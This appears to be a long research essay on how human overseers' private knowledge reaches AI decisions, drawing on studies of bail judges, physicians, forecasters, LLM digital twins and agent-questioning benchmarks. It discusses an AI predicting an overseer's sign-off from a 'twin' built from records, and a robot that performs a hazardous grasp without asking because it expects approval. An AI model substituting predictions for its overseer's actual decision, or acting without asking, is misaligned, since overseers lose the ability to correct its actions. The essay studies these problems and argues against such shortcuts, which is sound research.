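Several papers from 2026 report similar problems. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 12 experiments with the original Twin-2K-500 twins. In one, which tested how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for the humans). But the correlation between twins and people within each group was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would respond unusually. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several other models on the same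 data. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read 125 people's social media posts and complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. In one test of GPT-4, the average error for openness to experience was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) found that agents built from interviews with office workers matched the overall spread of opinions about new products but not the opinions of the individual workers.

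These failures partly reflect older models, since GPT-4 and the GPT-4.1 family are far behind current systems. In current work by Park and colleagues, the pattern reverses for the best-informed twins, which agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time. Twins based only on demographics agreed more with the generic simulation. Kinzinger and Hartmann reached a correlation of 0.59 using answers that a German household survey had collected for other purposes, so an employer's existing records might be enough to build a useful twin of an overseer.

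However, the twins of Park and colleagues were much worse at predicting choices involving real money. In five economic games, their best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins acted more like rational money-makers than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express their values in interviews without showing how they act when something is at stake.

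Average accuracy would be a particularly poor way to judge an AI that predicts sign-offs. Suppose an engineer approves 95 of every 100 releases. An AI that always predicts approval would be 95 percent accurate, but it would let through all five releases she would have stopped, which are the only ones where asking her would have changed the outcome.

### A choice that nobody has recorded

Suppose the engineer says she will drain the reservoir on the 12th, and the AI, which has seen her earlier repairs slip, predicts the 20th. The AI's date is probably the better forecast, and the AI should use it to estimate how much water the reservoir will hold on the 15th. But that forecast depends on her still intending to drain it. This afternoon a diver reports that the inlet will last another year, and she cancels the repair. If the AI releases water tonight because it expects her to drain the reservoir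 anyway, it will waste water she now wants to keep.

A better-informed AI might have anticipated this. It could have read the diver's report before she did, known how she usually responds to such reports, and estimated an 85 percent chance of cancellation. That estimate might be enough to justify a small, reversible step. But she has not made the decision yet, so no record contains it. If the AI asks her, she can decide, and as far as the repair is under her control, she can also carry out her decision.

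Her answer will become less reliable with time, since she may change her mind again or the contractor may let her down. It is most reliable just after she has decided, and for things she can do at once. A sign-off is the extreme case, because she approves or refuses a release by saying so, with no gap between intention and act. For a repair that depends on the weather, three contractors and her own persistence until spring, the AI may soon be the better judge of what will happen, provided she tells it when she gives up the plan.

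## Do people who override a better predictor improve its decisions?

When the psychologist Paul Meehl told the broken-leg story, he wanted someone to count how often people are right when they say a case is different. Courts, hospitals and companies have since let people overrule statistical predictions many thousands of times, and researchers have checked how some of those decisions turned out. An overseer with a useful fact can still make decisions worse, because she may misjudge how much it matters or give a hunch the same weight.

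### Bail judges

American judges often decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for items such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. The judge sees its scores in a report that also contains information the algorithm doesn't use, including a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

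The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12 percent of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which wouldn't show how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking and only moved the cut-off would get the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

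This judge jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient ones released the kinds of people the strict ones detained. If a judge released everyone below a certain score, that whole group's misconduct rate would be known. To estimate that rate, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. Without the near-random assignment, they could have said only that somewhere between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

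With it, they estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure is less certain (its standard error is 14 points). The judges kept about a sixth of defendants in jail, and 15.9 percent of those they released went on to commit misconduct. If they had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent.

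The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain who did well. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64. Different priorities do not seem to explain who did well either, since the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

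Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group of judges likely to do worse than the algorithm with a group that had a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. They did not differ significantly in experience, political affiliation or legal training, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

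The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference had to lie in what else they used. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they took into account was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have improved by considering only the algorithm's inputs.

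The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings, which predict a good deal. They also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), and the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct. The better judges barely reacted to such cases. In a survey, they put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less on demographic factors such as race.

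The judges generally decided from the written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes and in which they seldom asked the defendant anything. Most of the "private information" that made the better judges better was therefore in that report, and was private only in the sense that the algorithm did not fully use the report.

### Emergency physicians

An expert's private information may not be written down anywhere, which makes it hard to tell whether she is using any. Alur and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose two patients look identical to an algorithm, but a physician admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need urgent treatment. One such choice could be luck, but if she had only the algorithm's information, she couldn't tell the patients apart, and over many such pairs she would be wrong about as often as right.

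To run the test, the researchers match patients into pairs with identical inputs, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count the errors in the reshuffled data. They do this 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the reshuffled ones, the physicians must have been responding to something that the algorithm lacks, even if the researchers don't know what it was. Statistically, this tests whether the decision and the outcome are independent once the algorithm's inputs are fixed.

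Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients at three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors calculate from nine items such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The score leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a physician can ask whether the patient takes them. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

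In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other 956, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would have changed nothing. If the physicians had known only the nine inputs, the split should have been close to 22 and 22, so they clearly knew something more.

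Yet the physicians' decisions were correct for only 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79 percent. Both findings can be true because the test measures how well physicians can tell which patients with similar scores are in more danger, whereas overall accuracy also depends on how readily they admit people. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had an outcome that justified admission.

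Some of this was deliberate caution. The more accurate rule would have sent home 27 percent of the patients who needed admission, while the physicians sent home about 1 percent. A fairer comparison, like the one for judges, holds caution constant. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would also have caught 99 percent of the patients who needed admission, but it would have sent home only 19 percent of the rest, compared with the physicians' 24 percent. By this standard, the physicians did slightly better than the score. Raising the cut-off by one point would have caught 98 percent and sent home 33 percent of the rest. Whether the physicians or the score did better therefore depends on how bad it is to miss one more of every hundred patients who need admission.

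One weakness of the test is that an admission can influence the outcome used to justify it. A patient in hospital may receive an urgent procedure that he would not have received at home, and the procedure then counts as evidence that he needed to be admitted. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, which reduces the problem. The result is also specific to the nine inputs used. A system that read the patient's whole record might find the blood thinners there, if someone had recorded them.

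### Demand planners

Companies that make or sell goods usually start from a forecast that software calculates from past sales. Planners then adjust it for information the software does not have, such as a coming promotion or news from a customer. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined how well these adjustments work at four companies. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results for 66,068 forecasts from a retailer and makers of medicines, food and household products.

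Broken-leg cases should be rare, but the three manufacturers adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted 8 percent in one group of products and 14 percent in another. The table shows forecast error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' adjustments.

| Adjustment | Average error, software | Average error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
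|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast helped at both kinds of company, but raising one doubled the retailer's error. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments improved the typical forecast but increased the average error, because some of the raised forecasts were far too high. Percentages exaggerate this somewhat, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100 percent of actual sales but too high by any amount.

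Counting how often planners chose the right direction avoids that problem, and upward adjustments still look worse. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, sales were below the software's original figure about half the time. The manufacturers' planners made this mistake about a third of the time.

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. Among upward adjustments at the manufacturers, 74 percent of the larger half were right, compared with 55 percent of the smaller half. At the retailer the figures were 61 and 36 percent, so its planners' small upward adjustments were right less often than chance. Fildes and colleagues take the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. On this reading, a planner who knew about a big promotion changed the forecast a lot, while many small changes were based on little information. But the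 planners also overshot more when they made larger changes, correctly expecting the promotion to raise sales but overestimating by how much.

Optimism seems to be the main reason. Planners agreed on their forecasts at meetings with sales and marketing staff, and they tended to raise forecasts too far and lower them too little. Mistiming does not seem to explain the errors. If planners had merely expected a real increase a month too early, their next adjustment should usually have been right. But at the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction.

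The software was not a strong predictor either. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the software's forecast. Even with real information and weak forecasts to improve on, the planners made many forecasts worse.

### Giving a fact the wrong weight

A planner may average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using weights that stay about the same from case to case, whether or not the planner has information the algorithm lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this naive advice weighting.

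Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 lamps and 100 fans. A planner with no special knowledge of either would guess 80 of each. But she knows of a promotion, which the algorithm doesn't account for, that will add 60 fan sales, so she predicts 80 lamps and 140 fans. If she averages her forecasts with the algorithm's, she gets 90 lamps and 120 fans. If the algorithm's figures are better than her guesses of 80, she should have left lamps at 100 and raised fans to 160. Averaging made her adjust the algorithm's forecast too much for lamps, where she had no private knowledge, and too little for fans, where she did.

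In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average those forecasts with their own, which increased their errors by between 20 and 61 percent. Errors fell by 25 percent when the researchers told people which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it. In another experiment, errors fell by 34 percent when the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly supports asking a person how far the algorithm should move its forecast because of what she knows, instead of asking for her own forecast. This is in effect Elga's advice about the seeded clouds, to redo the better forecast with the missing fact included.

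A person can also give the AI's opinion too much weight by forgetting that it rests on the same evidence as her own. If a doctor and an AI have both read the same blood test, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. This mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI advice helps or harms people. In the model, the benefit depends on what the AI adds to what the person already knows.

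In a study of fact-checking, however, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy they found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases this way.

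That policy suits a task in which the AI's uncertainty shows where it needs help. It would work badly when an engineer knows something about her valley that the AI doesn't. If the AI has no record of a crew in the riverbed, it may be confident that a release is safe when it isn't, and it would not pass that case to her.

### Choosing the facts to suit the case

People often defend human judgement by pointing out that a doctor can ask a patient about anything unusual, while an algorithm uses the same inputs for everyone. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) worked out how much this flexibility is worth. In their model, the outcome depends on many yes-or-no facts about a person. The algorithm sees a large, fixed share of them, while the human sees a smaller share that can differ from person to person. Iakovlev and Liang deliberately favour the human by assuming that every conversation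 uncovers the facts that would help that person most.

They then make two assumptions about what people know in advance. The first is that, apart from some standard facts such as a patient's symptoms, nobody knows which facts matter or in which direction. The second is that adding facts to the model only allows more complicated relationships between facts and outcomes, without making the outcome more predictable overall. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected benefit of choosing facts to suit the case shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows. If the aim is accuracy, and under some further conditions on the payoffs, the algorithm with more facts eventually does better than the human. In one example, where the human sees 10 percent of the facts and the algorithm 90 percent, 14 facts are enough for this to happen.

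Suppose a patient is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, and each combination of answers has its own outcome, drawn independently of the others. For a doctor who learns two answers, 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations remain possible. Her best estimate is the average of their outcomes, which hardly depends on which two answers she learned because it covers so many combinations. She has 211 ways to choose up to two facts, but even the choice that moves her estimate most should move it by less than 1 percent of the typical spread in outcomes. An algorithm that sees 18 answers averages over only four combinations, one of which is the true one.

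A less informed evaluator can also be better for someone who does not want accuracy. A risk-averse worker whose pay equals the evaluation should prefer the evaluator who knows less, because that evaluator's estimates will vary less from the average.

The calculation's result depends heavily on its assumptions, under which any one fact means almost nothing until the evaluator knows nearly all the others. A broken leg is different, because everyone knows that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. Iakovlev and Liang accept that context can be very valuable if a fact's effect is known in advance, as with a patient with possible thyroid disease who lived near Chernobyl in 1986. Context can also be valuable if only a few facts matter and a person can mention them all.

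This separates two kinds of private knowledge an overseer may have. The engineer knows exactly what a flood would do to a crew in the riverbed, so the theorem gives no reason to discount what the foreman told her. If she only feels that this winter is unusual, without knowing what that implies for the release, her feeling is more like one of the model's 20 facts. The weaker judges seem to have made this kind of mistake when they detained people because of an out-of-state address. The address did make those defendants different, but it was little help in predicting what they would do.

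The contrast between a human who asks questions and a machine with fixed inputs is also out of date. Iakovlev and Liang noted in 2024 that language models blur it, because people can talk to them. They suggested reading the theorem as a comparison between two ways of using AI, and concluded that a patient who wants accuracy should prefer an algorithm trained on a great many facts to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals fewer. Current systems can combine the two, for example by reading a patient's entire record and then asking whether he has been fasting.

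AI is also good at choosing what to ask. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO starts with a little information about a simulated patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The physicians could also ask questions and order tests, according to Fortune (2025).

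However, such a test cannot measure private knowledge. The patients were simulated from the journal's published case records, so by asking questions, the AI could learn anything about them that a physician could. A family doctor may know that a real patient always understates his drinking, or that his wife left last month, but the physicians in this test had no such knowledge of the simulated patients. The gap in accuracy therefore measures how well each side chose its questions and interpreted the answers.

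### From older algorithms to current AI

The algorithms in the field studies were much narrower than today's AI. The bail algorithm added up points, the Glasgow-Blatchford score has nine inputs, and the planners' software mostly extrapolated past sales. We therefore cannot assume that 90 percent of people who override a current AI system would make its decisions worse, or that 10 percent would make them better.

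A language model could read much of the information that only the humans had in these studies, such as the pretrial officer's warnings, a note about blood thinners or the marketing department's calendar. If the better judges owed their advantage to the written report, an AI that read the whole report might remove that advantage. A more complex algorithm with the old inputs probably would not have done so, because Angelova and colleagues found that the simple bail scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning method.

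The human mistakes are more likely to recur with a more foresighted AI, because they did not depend on how the algorithm worked. An engineer who hears about a drowning in another valley may refuse safe water releases for a week, just as the weaker judges became stricter after a violent case. Such mistakes also do more damage when the AI is better. In the break-even calculation for the reservoir, an overseer who raises as many false alarms as before can start making decisions worse overall once the AI makes fewer mistakes for her to catch.

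Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by a quarter, but this may be harder to do with an AI agent. The algorithm had a short list of inputs, while an agent may have read mail, calendars and maintenance logs that nobody could reduce to a short list for the engineer. If she hears about a crew in the riverbed, she may not know whether the AI has already read the rota and planned the release for after they leave. She could then refuse a safe release, or approve a dangerous one because she assumed the AI had accounted for the crew.

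## Can the overseer's knowledge reach the decision through a yes or no?

The engineer who heard about the crew in the riverbed understood at once what a release would do to them. But an overseer can also know a decisive fact without realizing it matters, because only the AI has the foresight to see why.

Suppose the foreman told her instead that his crew would work overnight in an old quarry, half a kilometre from the river. The AI has calculated that the release will force water back through a disused drainage tunnel and flood the quarry floor. It has no record of anyone being there, so it treats the flooding as harmless. The engineer has never heard of the tunnel and has no reason to think the crew is in danger, so she approves the release.

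Somebody had to combine what she knew with the AI's flood forecast, and her "yes" did not do that. More careful thought would not have helped, because nothing she knew pointed to any danger, and neither would a better flood model, because the AI's forecast was already right.

### Two facts that mean nothing apart

The simplest version of the problem has two facts, A and B. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. An action is safe if A and B match and disastrous if they differ. The AI knows A and the overseer knows B.

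If A is 1, the action is disastrous when B is 0, so the AI puts the danger at 50 percent. It would give the same estimate if A were 0. The overseer's estimate is also 50 percent, whatever B is. When they exchange estimates, neither learns anything, because each would have said 50 percent in any case. But if the AI states that A is 1, the overseer can use B to tell whether the action is safe.

A sign-off does no better than an estimate here. Suppose a safe action gains 10 and a disaster loses 500. The overseer will refuse whatever B is, so the AI learns nothing about B from her refusal, and they both gain nothing. If they stated their facts instead, they could take the action in the half of cases where it is safe and gain 5 on average.

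This two-bit case comes from a footnote in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), but the general result is much older. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studied two people who start with the same beliefs, learn different things, and then take turns stating a probability and revising it. If each could have learned only a finite number of things, they must eventually agree. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by telling each other what they had learned.

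Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare, in that a small change in the odds usually removes the problem. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Both say one in six, whatever they rolled. If the dice are slightly uneven, a player who rolled a six might say 17.0 percent and a player who rolled something else 16.8 percent, so the estimate reveals whether the player rolled a six.

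People cannot rely on this, because they seldom state probabilities so exactly. An engineer who says "about one in six", or only yes or no, reveals nothing about what they saw. The reviewer adds that even a person who hears an exact figure may not be able to work out what the other must have seen.

### Protocols for reaching agreement

Computer scientists have designed procedures for this kind of exchange between a person and a model. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor and a model trained on far more patients than she will ever see. The doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into the model, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a prediction, she replies with hers, and they continue until their predictions agree.

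Neither has to be a perfect reasoner, but each must be calibrated whatever the other has just predicted. For example, in the cases where the doctor says 60 percent and the model answers 30 percent, the event must happen 30 percent of the time. If both meet this condition over a long series of cases, then in all but a share δ of them, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. In those cases, their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones.

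If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. The two can instead tell each other only which action they prefer, such as a treatment, and agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own. The limit then falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Many exchanges would end much sooner, but few engineers would answer an AI even ten times about one release.

The two-bit case shows that agreement is also not enough, so *Collaborative Prediction* adds a guarantee about accuracy. Under a stronger condition on how each party learns, their final predictions are, on average over a long series, about as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything the two parties know, even though neither reveals any facts. The same holds for other kinds of formula that meet one condition: whenever a formula using both parties' facts predicts better than a constant guess, some formula using only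 one party's facts must also do so, at least slightly.

The two-bit case fails this test. A rule that uses both A and B predicts the danger perfectly, but no rule that uses only one of them, and no weighted sum of the two, does better than 50 percent. Two parties who say 50 percent forever therefore satisfy the guarantee. The protocol is useful when each party's knowledge, by itself, improves its prediction at least slightly. The engineer's knowledge of the crew wrongly made her think the release was safer.

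### When a request is a warning

An AI can also pass on some of what it knows by choosing when to ask. Tong shows this with the warehouse robot that has found a failing shelf bracket. The operator cannot inspect the bracket, and the robot does not know how much she minds each outcome. The table gives the values for an operator who minds accidents a great deal.

| Outcome of the grasp | Value to her | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is failing |
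|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Average value | | +430 | −840 |

The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the grasp is hazardous, so she expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840, or +49, and would approve it. The robot can only act or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. Because it expects her to approve, it makes the hazardous grasp without asking, even though it shares her aims and knows that the bracket is failing.

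She would treat a request for review as a formality. But if both understand that the robot asks only about hazardous grasps, she can infer from the request that the bracket is failing. She then expects −840 instead of +49, and refuses. The robot thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that she is the kind of operator who would object. Even so, asking gains an average of 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96, per proposal compared with never asking.

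This works only if the robot is selective about when it asks. The operator refuses when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 34 percent. If the robot asked about every grasp, a request would leave her estimate at 30 percent and she would approve them all. An approval step that covers every action has this effect, because the overseer can't tell which proposals the AI has particular doubts about. The system could fix this by marking those proposals.

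Without such an understanding, the operator could still learn from experience. In the example, a sound bracket never causes a toppled stack or a dropped item, so the operator would learn of the fault from the first accident, too late to prevent it.

Only the operator knows how much she minds a toppled stack. Once she knows that the bracket is failing, she can do the rest of the reasoning herself and convey her decision in a single word. The same would be true in the two-bit case if the AI stated A, and at the reservoir if it mentioned that the quarry would flood. But the AI may foresee hundreds of effects of a release, and it does not know which of them the overseer's knowledge bears on. If it listed them all, she could easily miss the quarry.

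### Leaving room for what the person knows

Sometimes designers know in advance what kind of fact the overseer will know, and can plan the AI's recommendations around it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people, who decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and the applicant's personality type. The person saw only the job, and the algorithm saw only the personality type. Either fact alone allowed the right decision 76 percent of the time.

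All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. One algorithm, which McLaughlin and Spiess call predictive, recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. A complementary algorithm used the same rule but left out the engineering applicants, on the assumption that people would hire them whatever it recommended. The two algorithms' recommendations differed for only one of the five personality types.

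People made the right decision 69.5 percent of the time without advice, 76.2 percent with the predictive algorithm and 81.6 percent with the complementary one. The complementary algorithm led to better decisions because people overrode its advice for the engineers, as its designers had expected. If everyone had always followed the advice, it could not have beaten the predictive one, which was as accurate as an algorithm could be without knowing the job.

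McLaughlin and Spiess also let some algorithms withhold a recommendation and leave the person to decide. In theory, a complementary algorithm with this option should have done best, since a perfectly rational person using it would have been right 96 percent of the time. The people who used it were right 80.1 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that people do worse with more complicated advice.

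The participants could see a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the algorithm, so they knew what their private fact implied. The designers also knew which fact each person would have. A water authority might similarly know that its engineers can hear when the gate is sticking, and have the AI leave that judgement to them. But the authority could not plan for a lunch conversation it does not know about, so the engineer has to bring that up herself.

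### What people leave out

People are often bad at bringing up what only they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and his rivals had four each. In one version, each student read two of A's good points and all four of his bad ones. Each also read all four of B's good points and just one of his bad ones. Together, the four students still had all the information.

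According to *Group decision making*, groups whose members all had full information chose the best candidate 83 percent of the time, but groups whose information was divided among members rarely did. Stasser and Titus found that the groups with divided information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Psychologists call this division of information a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

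Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of the four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact that only one knows will come up 30 percent of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, so the engineer who thinks a release is safe has no reason to mention a quarry.

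Social pressure may add to this. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people judge each other more capable when they mention things the others already know. Experts and leaders, who have less to prove, mention more of what only they know. An engineer working with an AI that forecasts better than she does may not feel like the expert, so she may mention less of what only she knows.

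In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

An AI can get people to share more facts, but that may not improve their decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups, the language model GPT-4o acted as facilitator and prompted quiet members by name. These groups mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. But only 23 percent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had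 simply counted the points raised for and against each city, 63 percent would have chosen the best one, so people did not give enough weight to the facts they had heard.

Groups of AI agents have a similar problem, though their weakness is mainly in sharing facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

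Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-4.1 agents to disclose everything at the start, their accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. Just telling the agents to share everything was much less effective, and they chose correctly 46.7 percent of the time on three tasks.

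A short routine raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80 percent, nearly as high as with full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. Current models may need this routine less, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and the best of the 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent without it.

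### Whether agents ask

If the AI asks for the missing fact, the overseer does not have to guess what is relevant. Benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that agents still ask too few questions, and often about the wrong things.

*iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone-operating agents tasks with missing details. An agent can infer some of these from the user's history, but only the user knows the rest. By default, the best agent asked the user for 44.3 percent of the details that only the user knew. Between 23 and 40 percent of the questions agents asked were unnecessary.

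*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated users. In information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. When users wanted to review an action before the agent took it, agents consulted them in 78 percent of cases, but mostly just to ask for confirmation.

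An agent can also succeed without asking, by guessing well. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks with ambiguous user requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose the right item while at least two were still plausible. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. The success rate alone would overstate how much these agents knew about what the user wanted.

Training can improve an agent's judgment of when to ask a question. *CLEAT* (2026) presents one training method and reports that the resulting agent asked a question for 85.6 percent of incomplete instructions. For about 84 percent of all instructions, complete and incomplete, it correctly judged whether it needed to ask.

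These tests cannot show how often deployed agents ask, and the gaps in their requests are fairly easy to notice. A request for "the blue one" is obviously incomplete if there are two blue ones. The plan to release water had no visible gap, because the AI had assumed that the quarry was empty. To ask whether it was, the AI would have to examine its own assumptions and identify the ones that a person nearby might know to be false.

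### Four ways to ask for a sign-off

The table compares four interfaces, using the example of the crew in the quarry and the engineer's promise that somebody will telephone the village. With each interface, she gives her yes or no at the end.

| Interface | The crew in the quarry | The promise to the village |
|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | She approves, and nobody notices the danger | She can refuse, but the AI does not learn why |
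| Yes or no with reasons | The AI finds out if she mentions the crew as a reason for approving | She gives the promise as her reason, and the AI can arrange the call |
| The AI's specific questions | The AI finds out if it asks whether anyone is in the quarry | The AI does not find out unless it thinks to ask |
| Open exchange | Either can mention the quarry | She can mention the promise, if she remembers it |

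A bare yes or no carries very little information. It conveys one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. An engineer who approves 95 percent of releases conveys about 0.29 bits per answer on average. Her refusal also leaves the AI to guess what to do next. If she refused because a crew is in danger, the AI should wait until morning, but if she refused because of her promise, somebody only has to make a telephone call.

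Reasons can be even more useful with approvals than with refusals. If the engineer writes "fine, the crew is up at the quarry tonight", the AI learns the fact it lacked, although she meant it as reassurance. A system that asks for reasons only when she refuses would miss it. But by the fortieth approval of the day, she will probably just write "OK". Her stated reason may also differ from the real one, as the shoppers' explanations for choosing stockings did.

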